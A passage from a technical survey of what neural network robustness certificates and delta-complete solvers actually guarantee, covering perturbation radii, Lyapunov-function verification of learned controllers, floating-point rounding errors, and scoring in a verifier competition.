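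A change that nobody can see should not alter the correct label of an image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still limits the attacker for this reason. For CIFAR-10, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, judged changes of 8/255 to be invisible. At 16/255 some altered images looked partly like another class, and at 32/255 many had changed class altogether. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by contrast, calls changes of 16/255 barely detectable and puts the point where people stop recognising the class at about 30/255. By either account 8/255 is small enough, but the disturbances in actual use may be larger.

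Researchers need a common radius to measure progress, but comparability has no bearing on safety. Neither do the limits of current methods, which may have influenced the standard radii more than researchers admit in their papers. In *adversarial training*, the network learns from altered images that an attack has found. On digits, this breaks down just above the standard radius, above 0.3 according to *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) and above about 0.35 according to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020). Certification has often been limited to smaller radii. Among the CIFAR-10 defences compared in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the certified one was meant for 2/255 and two uncertified ones for 8/255. If the car manufacturer proved the sensor guarantee only up to 0.02 m because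 the verifier could not handle more, the proof would be valid but would not cover the sensor's larger errors, which reach 0.1 m.

### When the ball is too large

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways to fail near an input x that the network labels correctly. Write c(x) for the network's label and O(x) for the label that people would give. For an altered input x′ within the radius:

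- A sensitivity error occurs when c(x′) ≠ c(x) although O(x′) = O(x). The network changes its answer when it should not.
- An invariance error occurs when c(x′) = c(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x), and people still recognise x′ as belonging to some class. The network keeps its answer when it should change it.

A robustness certificate rules out sensitivity errors inside the ball, but it also guarantees an invariance error there if the correct label changes within it.

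Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched slightly rotated, shifted and resized images of other digits for a similar one, then moved the test digit's pixels towards it by no more than the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled samples of the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

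| Radius (ℓ∞) | New label, automated changes | New label, changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They gave the images for radius 0.4 to a classifier that other researchers had certified at 87% for that radius. It returned the original label for 96% of the automated images but agreed with the people on only 60% (the paper's detailed results give 63%). It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made images, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The table alone is nearly enough to predict these figures. People saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-made images, so a classifier that cannot change its answer can be right only on the other 12%.

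The proof was correct. The 87% is a certified accuracy, so it counts digits whose predicted label stays fixed throughout the ball, even where the image has become a different digit. The 12% comes from deliberate worst cases, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier errs in ordinary use or at a random point in the ball. It does show that nobody should read the 87% as accuracy against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4. The row for 0.3 may be more troubling, because 0.3 is the standard radius and people already saw a new digit in about a quarter of the hand-made images.

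An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images of different digits in their MNIST sample were 0.88 apart. Balls of radius 0.4 around images of different digits therefore never overlap, and a network can keep one label throughout each ball without contradicting any label in the sample. The dataset has no examples in the gaps between digits, where people start to see a different digit.

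The same measurements show how much a suitable radius depends on the data. The smallest distance is 0.27 for CIFAR-10 but 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Two balls of radius 8/255 take up 0.063 of the distance between their centres, which is far less than 0.27 but almost all of 0.07.

### Why no distance solves the problem

Sometimes no radius avoids both kinds of error. An example is the task of saying whether a strip of five pixels contains one bright line or is blank.

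| Strip | Correct label | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 | Line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 | Line | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | Blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the line by one pixel changes the strip at least as much as deleting it, in all three norms. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.9 does not cover the shifted line, so the network may get it wrong. Increasing the radius to 1.5 covers the shifted line but also requires the network to classify a blank strip as containing a line.

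Tramèr and colleagues call this distance-oracle misalignment, where the "oracle" is whoever supplies the correct labels. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. The strip shows that the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are all misaligned even for a trivial task. In the paper's example with a real photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise.

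Perhaps someone could invent a better distance. The paper proves a lemma that an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, and the argument is short:

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Store one correctly labelled example of each class, which means ten images for digits.
2. Given a new image, measure its distance to each stored example. By the definition of alignment, the example with the same label is closer than all the others.
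3. Return the label of the closest example. It is always correct, so the distance has given us a perfect classifier.
4. Conversely, suppose we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

So anyone who could draw the ideal ball around every image would no longer need the network. But the lemma is about a distance that works for all inputs, and engineers often don't need one. A small ball may contain only images that share the same correct label, and an imperfect distance may be good enough for one task.

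### When the ball is too small

A small ball avoids invariance errors by leaving out most of the ways in which an image can change. Turning or shifting a photograph slightly can greatly change the pixels along the edges of objects in it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that people would hardly notice a shift of one pixel, although for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. They also cited an experiment in which moving one object in the background sometimes caused a detector to miss or mislabel others. A thin fog that blends 4% white into a photograph moves a black pixel by about 10 brightness steps, which already puts the image outside a ball of radius 8/255. Similarly, rewording a text can change more words than its certificate allows.

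Gilmer and colleagues mainly argued that real attackers rarely have a reason to stay inside such a ball. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will accept a cropped picture or a large border. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original image for it to be close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern of stickers. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

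This is a strong objection to using small norms to model attackers. It is weaker against a guarantee about accidents, since sensor noise is a small change to many numbers at once.

Croce and colleagues reply that robustness in a small ball is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary if the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, because a classifier that is always right must then give one answer there. But the results on digits show that at radius 0.4, the correct label changes within the ball around many of them. A perfect classifier would change its answer too and fail certification on those digits, so passing is not necessary at that radius.

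Training a network to be robust in a small ball also changes how it behaves outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that even training with radii below 0.1 made digit classifiers more prone to invariance errors on their altered images than a network with no such training. Mouton and colleagues, however, found a benefit on four of five medical datasets when the images had natural-looking damage, such as blur and altered contrast. On one of these, PathMNIST, adversarial training at 4/255 raised balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, from 25% to 46% on damaged images but lowered it from 89% to 76% on clean ones. A certificate for the small ball would not have revealed either effect, so a manufacturer who cares about blur or fog has to test for them separately.

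### Radii for individual inputs

One alternative is to give each input its own radius instead of a common one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines an input's robustness radius as the distance at which the network first gives a wrong label, and certification methods give a lower bound on this radius. The bound is more informative than a pass or fail at 8/255, but as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out, users eventually compare it with a radius they chose in advance.

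A certified radius can also be too large for an individual input. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If a certificate for x reaches beyond ε\*(x), it guarantees an invariance error. Ideally, a report would give both the certified radius and ε\*(x) for every input, but finding ε\*(x) takes human judgement, and their automated search often failed where a person with an image editor succeeded.

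Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether its label can change within a given radius, so contrast might provide an estimate of this with little computation. They also trained networks for a radius of 16/255 without requiring the same answer throughout the ball. For altered images that may have begun to look like another class, they used a training target that blends the network's answers to the original and to a more strongly altered version. This suits the problem better than a fixed label, but an ordinary certificate can no longer express the result.

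The problem is extreme for text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a certificate against text appended to a request, whose radius is either zero or infinite. The paper notes that even an infinite radius can mislead, because a short suffix may change what the request means.

### Sets defined by meaning

Another option is to replace the ball with a set of real-world changes, often called semantic perturbations, such as "every rotation up to 10 degrees" or "every camera position within 5 cm". For the strip of pixels, the set "shift the line by up to one pixel" includes the shifted line and excludes the blank strip, which no ball in the three norms could do. Croce and colleagues list several families of this kind, including spatial and colour changes. The camera movements in the MetaRoom problems are another example.

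The main advantage is that engineers can compare the set with something they can measure, such as how far a camera mount shakes. They can also see more easily when the set is too large, for example when it includes rotations that turn a 6 into a 9. Few people could say what an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 does to a 6.

A proof of robustness to rotation covers only rotation, and a camera in the rain may be tilted, wet and noisy at once. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers with small rotations and shifts combined with an ℓ∞ ball. These classifiers agreed with people on the altered images more often than classifiers trained with the ball alone did, but when trained for large radii, they still did worse than a network with no robustness training.

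What a guarantee means depends on the kind of proof as well as the set of allowed changes. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which checks whether a network keeps its answers after a compiler has optimised it, tested a set in which only the nine pixels in one corner of a digit image change. Its certificates are probabilistic, so they allow rare failures among random changes. In two tests, an attack on the same nine pixels succeeded within the certified radius on 43% and 36% of the images, so that radius should not be read as a worst-case guarantee.

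### Accuracy at every radius

Researchers can also avoid choosing a single radius by plotting accuracy against the radius. The choice of radius can decide which network looks best. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, using attacks to estimate the error. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error at a radius of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%, compared with 73% for the best network). Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences depended on the radius. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping lists of radii, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every radius on the first list and the other does better at every radius on the second.

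A curve also shows when a network is robust only up to the radius used in training. In one test by Tramèr and colleagues, a digit classifier trained at a radius of 0.3 kept 92% accuracy against an attack of that size but only 7% at 0.4. The result at 0.3 alone would not reveal this drop.

Summarising the curve still requires choosing a maximum radius. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* reduces each curve to the area beneath it up to that radius. The paper uses two limits, 16/255 and 30/255, and people can see changes of the sizes between them.

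## Delta-satisfiability: logical answers that allow a small error

The braking car's distance guarantee allows a small error in the requirement, whereas a robustness certificate allows for errors in the input. A stop at 1.99 m counts as meeting the car's 2 m rule. This kind of tolerance usually comes from the satisfiability solver, the software that checks the requirement.

Such a solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of constraints. For the constraints x² + y² ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1.5, the correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), because x + y is never more than about 1.41 inside the unit circle. If the second constraint is x + y ≥ 1.4, the answer is "sat", and x = y = 0.7 is a solution. Engineers want the answer "unsat" when the constraints describe a failure, such as a dangerous run of the braking car.

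### Why exact answers are not always possible

If the constraints contain only polynomials, an exact answer is always possible in principle. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for this, although the known methods become extremely slow as the number of variables grows. If the constraints can also contain the sine function, no algorithm can always give an exact answer. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, an exact solver for such constraints could be used to find out whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey of such results, explains that the difficulty remains if the formulas use sin x instead of sin πx.

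That argument needs variables that can grow without limit, but speeds and angles in real systems are bounded. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, thought it plausible that the bounded problem with sine is undecidable too. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020), however, cites a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie that gives an exact algorithm for deciding formulas with sine on bounded intervals if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

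Gao and colleagues show that bounding the variables does not make every constraint decidable when the constraints can use any computable function. For any computer program, let *a* be the number whose *i*-th binary digit after the point is 1 if the program has stopped within *i* steps, and 0 otherwise. We can compute *a* to any number of digits. But *a* is zero exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. So no solver can always decide whether *a* = 0, even though this constraint contains no variables.

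Allowing a small error δ removes the difficulty. We can compute a with an error below δ/4. If the result is at least δ/2, then a is not zero. If the result is smaller, then a is less than δ. We can always reach one of these two conclusions without having to tell zero apart from a very small number.

### The weakened formula and the two answers

The δ-weakening of a formula loosens every constraint by δ and leaves the ranges of the variables unchanged.

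| Constraint | After δ-weakening |
|---|---|
| t = 0 | −δ ≤ t ≤ δ |
| t ≥ 0 | t ≥ −δ |
| t > 0 | t > −δ |
| t ≠ 0 | Always true |

Gao and colleagues call a procedure δ-complete if it always stops and correctly gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so at least one of the two answers is always correct. If the weakened formula has a solution and the original does not, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

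Take the constraint x² + 0.0005 = 0, with x between −1 and 1. It has no solution, because the left side is never below 0.0005. With δ = 0.001, the weakened constraint requires only that x² + 0.0005 be at most 0.001, which is true at x = 0. The solver may therefore answer "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001, no x satisfies even the weakened constraint, so the solver must answer "unsat". Changing the sign of the constant produces a constraint that does have solutions:

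| Constraint | Exact solutions | Permitted answers, δ = 0.001 | Permitted answers, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 0.0005 = 0 | None | "Unsat" or "δ-sat" | "Unsat" |
| x² − 0.0005 = 0 | About ±0.0224 | "δ-sat" | "δ-sat" |

Someone who sees only "δ-sat" at δ = 0.001 cannot tell which of the two constraints the solver received. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) criticises δ-satisfiability for this reason.

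*MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) describes a solver for problems with sine and exponential functions that can answer "sat" instead of "δ-sat" when it has confirmed an exact solution. In a second mode, it never answers "δ-sat" but reduces δ and tries again, so it may never finish. On a standard collection of 2,512 problems, the solver outperformed three established ones, including dReal, the best-known δ-complete solver.

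### How the solver reaches an answer

Gao and colleagues prove that a δ-complete procedure exists whenever the variables are bounded and the functions are computable. The proof relies on a modulus of continuity, which is a rule that says how close two inputs must be for the outputs to differ by less than a given amount. On the range from −1 to 1, for example, the slope of x² + 0.0005 is never steeper than 2, so inputs less than d apart have outputs less than 2d apart. For a single constraint f(x) = 0, the procedure is:

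1. Find a distance d such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two inputs closer than d.
2. Lay a grid over the range so that every x is closer than d to some grid point.
3. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If some computed value is less than δ/2 from zero, the true value there is less than 5δ/8 from zero. That grid point solves the weakened constraint, so answer "δ-sat".
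5. Otherwise, the true value at every grid point is at least 3δ/8 from zero. Between grid points, f can come closer to zero by less than δ/4, so it stays more than δ/8 away. Answer "unsat".

For x² + 0.0005 = 0 and δ = 0.001, the grid needs about 8,000 points. At x = 0, the left side equals exactly δ/2, so the small error in step 3 can determine which answer the procedure returns, and both answers are correct.

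A grid is useful for the proof but impractical to search, since six variables with 8,000 values each make about 2.6 × 10²³ points. dReal instead works with whole boxes of values, much as branch-and-bound verifiers do for neural networks. It alternates between pruning and branching. Pruning uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. For example, suppose x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is above 2, then y² is above 4, but x is at most 2, so the solver can discard the upper half of y's range in one step. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver branches by cutting the box in two. If it has discarded every box, it returns "unsat". If a box survives pruning and is so small that no constraint can vary by more than δ inside it, the solver returns "δ-sat".

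The definition allows false alarms near the limit but does not require them. For x² + 0.0005 = 0, pruning can discard the entire range at once because x² is never negative, so a good solver would answer "unsat" even at δ = 0.001.

An "unsat" answer is trustworthy only if pruning never discards a true solution, and software errors can make it do so. While building dReal, Gao, Kong and Clarke found that a standard C library, in one rounding mode, returned more than 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592, although the sine of a real number is never above 1 (*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, 2014). They therefore made dReal write out a proof of each "unsat" answer for a separate program to check, but the checker could not confirm all the proofs.

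### Searching for a failure or for a design

For the braking car with δ = 0.01 m, a search for a dangerous run can prove the full 2 m, but a search for a brake setting can guarantee only 1.99 m. In both searches, the solver can accept results that miss the exact condition by up to δ. It may report a safe run as dangerous, which leads to needless caution, or accept a brake setting that falls short of 2 m, which leads to false assurance.

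| The solver searches for | "Unsat" means | "δ-sat" means |
|---|---|---|
| A violation | No violation exists | A violation or a near violation exists |
| A safe design | No design meets the requirement | Some design meets it or nearly does |

In a design search, engineers can correct for the error by first tightening the requirement by δ. If they ask for a setting that stops the car at least 2.01 m away, "δ-sat" means that some setting stops it at least 2 m away. In *Descriptive Control Theory*, Gao (2014) likewise recommends strengthening formulas to choose parameters and weakening them to confirm a property. However, "unsat" then rules out only settings that achieve at least 2.01 m, so one that achieves 2.005 m may still exist. Engineers can also take the setting from an ordinary design search, hold it fixed, and run a separate search for violations. If the second search returns "unsat",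 it proves that the setting has no violations, however small.

Design searches are more complicated because they contain a search for violations. The solver must decide whether some setting x gives f(x, y) ≥ 0 for every run y. To reject a setting, it has to find a run with f(x, y) < 0, but the slack in this inner search can make it return a run where f(x, y) ≥ 0. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, point out that such false counterexamples do not rule out the setting, so the solver could return a design that fails even the weakened requirement.

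Kong and colleagues solve this by searching for runs that fail by at least s, with f(x, y) ≤ −s, and giving the inner search a slack δ′ smaller than s. Any run it finds has f(x, y) ≤ −s + δ′, which is below zero, so the counterexample is real. If it finds none, f(x, y) is above −s for every run, so the design satisfies the weakened requirement as long as s is smaller than δ. In their experiments, they set s to 0.99δ and δ′ to 0.98δ.

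### Does a near violation matter?

Gao and colleagues argue that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe, and in some cases they are clearly right. Suppose a controller's error starts at exactly zero and doubles at every step. The error then stays at zero, so an exact solver would prove the system safe. But if each equation may be off by 0.001, the error can exceed 1 after nine steps. Any real disturbance would grow in the same way, so a warning from a solver that allows this error is more useful than the exact proof.

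But loosening the equations by δ can allow states that are physically impossible. A model of a car might describe its heading by two numbers, s and c, with s² + c² = 1. With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula also permits s² + c² = 1.01, which no heading satisfies. An alarm that depends on such values is an artifact of the calculation. The argument is also weaker if the limit already includes a safety margin. If engineers chose 2 m because anything above 1.5 m is harmless, a car that might stop at 1.995 m is still safe.

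Whether δ is small also depends on the units. If the engineers measure distance in kilometres, the requirement is a gap of at least 0.002 km, and a δ of 0.01 means 10 m. A search for violations may then flag a car that stops almost 12 m from the obstacle. A design search may accept a gap of −0.008 km, which puts the car 8 m past the point of impact. The same δ is also too large for a limit of 0.001 on the probability of a crash, because it raises the limit to 0.011, eleven times as high.

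The remedy is to choose a separate slack for each constraint, as Gao does in an example about whether a process can get from one state to another. The example has one error bound for the starting point, another for the motion and a third for the end point. Multiplying a constraint by a constant has the same effect. If t = 0 becomes 1,000t = 0, its solutions stay the same, but a slack of δ now lets t differ from zero by at most δ/1,000. A value of δ therefore means little to a reader who has not seen the constraints and their units.

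Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not apply to mathematics. They write that one-sided errors are "not directly useful" for proving theorems, because a theorem is either true or false and a near counterexample does not disprove it. They suggest searching for a counterexample with smaller and smaller δ, since a single "unsat" proves the theorem. This can work for a strict inequality such as x² + 0.0005 > 0, but it fails for x² ≥ 0. A counterexample would need x² < 0. The weakened version is x² < δ, which x = 0 satisfies for every positive δ, so a solver may answer "δ-sat" however small δ is.

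There is also no general way to tell in advance whether the slack could affect the answer. Gao and colleagues call a formula δ-robust if weakening it does not change whether it is true. They prove that if a class of formulas is undecidable, no algorithm can decide which formulas in it are δ-robust.

### Lyapunov functions for learned controllers

Controllers for robots and vehicles are a major application of δ-complete solvers. Suppose a system should settle at an equilibrium x = 0, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, much like an energy, and V̇ is the rate at which that number changes as the system moves. If V(0) = 0, and V > 0 and V̇ < 0 at every other state in a region, then the equilibrium is stable, and the system approaches it from any starting point in a set of the form V ≤ β that lies inside the region.

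Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller together with a neural network that represents V. After each round of training, dReal searches for a state that violates the conditions. Any state it finds becomes a new training example, so a false alarm does little harm. If dReal returns "unsat", the process stops, and the conditions hold at every state the search covered. The tolerance δ does not weaken this proof, because dReal searches for a violation.

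The search cannot cover the equilibrium. For the one-variable system ẋ = −x, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function, with V̇ = −2x². A violation would need x ≠ 0 and −2x² ≥ 0. After weakening, the first constraint no longer excludes any point, and the second becomes −2x² ≥ −δ, which x = 0 satisfies for every δ. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) identifies the same obstacle, which arises because V̇ is always zero at the equilibrium.

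Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball of radius r around the equilibrium, replacing x ≠ 0 with x² ≥ r². For the one-variable system with δ = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the weakened constraints are x² ≥ 0.03 and x² ≤ 0.005. These contradict each other, so the solver must return "unsat". With r = 0.1, the first constraint becomes x² ≥ 0, and the false alarm is possible again. So δ has to be much smaller than r², as the paper recommends.

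Because the proof excludes a ball around the equilibrium, it shows that the system ends up near the equilibrium and stays near it, but not that it converges to the equilibrium, as the usual definition of asymptotic stability requires. Outside the ball, V keeps falling, so the system must eventually enter it. The proof doesn't establish how V behaves inside, so the system might leave again. If it does, V will be no higher than its largest value in the ball, and will then start to fall again.

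How much this matters depends on the size of the ball. The paper describes states inside it as physically insignificant, and gives these figures for three of its four systems:

| System | Radius of the region covered | Radius of the excluded ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Vehicle following a path | 0.8 | 0.1 | 13% |
| Two-link balancing robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |

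If the pendulum's angle is in radians, as is usual, a radius of 0.2 includes tilts of up to about 11 degrees, which is not negligible. For the balancing robot, the ball extends a fifth of the way to the edge of the region. These radii are for the final check; during training, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.5, as large as the robot's whole region.

For the balancing robot and the fourth system, a ducted fan that hovers like a landing aircraft, Chang and colleagues also "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An "unsat" answer is exact only for the conditions dReal checks. In these two cases, those conditions were weaker than the ones that define a Lyapunov function, so a function could again pass the check without meeting the exact conditions.

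Kong and colleagues tackled the design version of the problem by having their solver search for V directly among quadratic functions. For a pendulum, they tightened the conditions to V > 0.5 and V̇ < −0.5, so with δ = 0.05 the answer still guarantees V ≥ 0.45 and V̇ ≤ −0.45 everywhere between radius 0.1 and radius 1. For a second system, whose equations change over time, they required only V > 0 and V̇ < 0 with the same δ, so the answer guarantees only V ≥ −0.05 and V̇ ≤ 0.05. A direct calculation confirms that the function they found meets the exact conditions at the times the search covered, from 0.1 to 1, so the slack did no harm in this example. But the function fails soon afterwards, at times the search did not cover. At time π/2 and state (0.4, −0.765), V̇ is about +0.87.

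### Closing the gap at the equilibrium

Later work found ways to cover the excluded ball. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses a simple quadratic function near the equilibrium and rewrites the condition so that it no longer shrinks to zero there. A one-variable example shows the idea. Let ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², so that V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴. The slope of x³ is 3x², so by the mean value theorem x³ is no larger in size than 3x² times |x|. It follows that

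V̇ ≤ −2x²(1 − 3x²).

Checking that 3x² < 1 is now enough. For |x| up to 0.5, the left side is at most 0.75, so the solver must answer "unsat" for any δ below 0.25. The margin is largest at x = 0, where the original condition had none. If the proof using the quadratic function establishes convergence from every point in the excluded ball, the two proofs together show that the system settles at the equilibrium.

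Papers from August 2026 still divide the problem this way. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the inner region with a bound derived by hand and checks the rest with either dReal or α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also excludes a small ball from the solver's search and uses a quadratic function there. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal on systems with random disturbances, where convergence is probabilistic.

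Network size limits dReal more severely. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) could run dReal only on a simplified version of its problem because its network had too many parameters. Exact solvers avoid δ altogether. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses one, but that solver guarantees a correct answer only for polynomials, which excludes the sine in a pendulum's equations and the tanh function in the networks of Chang and colleagues.

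To show only that a system stays out of danger, engineers can instead use a barrier function B, which is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B is strictly decreasing wherever B = 0, the system can never cross to the unsafe side. The solver searches for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0. Weakening changes these conditions to −δ ≤ B ≤ δ and Ḃ ≥ −δ, so the search covers a thin band around the surface B = 0. If B falls faster than δ throughout that band, which requires the equilibrium to lie outside it, the solver must return "unsat", and no state on the surface needs an exemption.

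## Rounding error and the gap between the proof and the running system

The proofs in the last three sections are mostly about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The braking car's computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. A guarantee proved for the network with exact arithmetic can therefore be false for the program in the car. The verifier that produces the proof also rounds, which can make the proof itself wrong.

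### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53.

Szász and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which should equal 1. The number 2²⁴ + 1 is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, one more than single precision can hold. The computer therefore rounds it to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer of 1. If this sum were a network's margin, single precision would produce a tie where double precision produces a clear label.

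The order of the operations matters too. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. A neural network may add up thousands of products for each unit in a layer, in an order that depends on the software, the processor and how the processor divides the work among its parallel parts. On some systems the order varies from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for a network in exact arithmetic can be unsound for the network as it runs.

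### When rounding breaks a certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates, where a certifier declares an input robust but the running network gives a different label to another input within the radius. The certifier in these tests uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the margin can change, and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It also tends to underestimate the true radius, which might compensate for rounding in the network.

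Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at tiny ℓ2 radii. These radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, reached 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, and stayed below 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision. A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates at the radii researchers normally use for these networks, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, because the rounding errors were smaller than the margins.

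That reassurance depends on where the network comes from. Murray also altered the weights of each network to make its rounding errors much larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that the network labeled differently. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss cases. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, so its certificates are weak evidence about a network from an untrusted source.

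Rounding inside the certifier can cause even worse errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier certifier could compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with extremely small weights. Their example network takes a single number and returns one label for positive numbers and another for negative ones. For the input 1, the true radius is 1, because the label changes at zero. But a Lipschitz constant of 0 means the margin never changes, so the certifier would approve any radius, even a million.

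The same program had two ordinary bugs. One made it certify outputs in which all the scores were equal. The other made it compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for some networks. For one altered digit classifier, the program reported that 98.42% of test digits were both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found images within that radius that changed the label for 8,682 of the certified digits.

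### One competition, two sets of results

Rounding error became an issue in the 2025 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem describes a failure, so an answer of "unsat" is a claim to have proved that the failure cannot occur, and a tool that answers "sat" must supply a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the network fails as claimed, the "unsat" answers were wrong.

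In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that this check could depend on the hardware. Some counterexamples violated the requirement on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers therefore scored the same answers twice, once with zero tolerance and once also accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the results for the main track, where "incorrect" includes "sat" answers with no counterexample.

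| Tool | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, 10⁻⁶ | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1228.4 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

Under the looser rule, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, and its correct "unsat" answers fell by the same 382, from 1,122 to 740. For the other tools too, the rise in errors exactly matches the fall in correct "unsat" answers, so the tolerance turned claims of proof into errors. NNV had no errors under the strict rule and 19 under the looser one, which moved it from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. Kaulen and colleagues used the strict scoring for the rankings in their summary of the tools.

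It is hard to say which scoring was fairer. If the smallest margin in a problem is 10⁻⁷, a proof of robustness is correct, but the tool is penalized for it under the tolerance. The strict rule, however, accepts a false claim of proof if the counterexample failed only because the checking machine rounded differently. The totals don't show how many of SobolBox's 382 answers fall into each group.

### The 2026 rule and its limits

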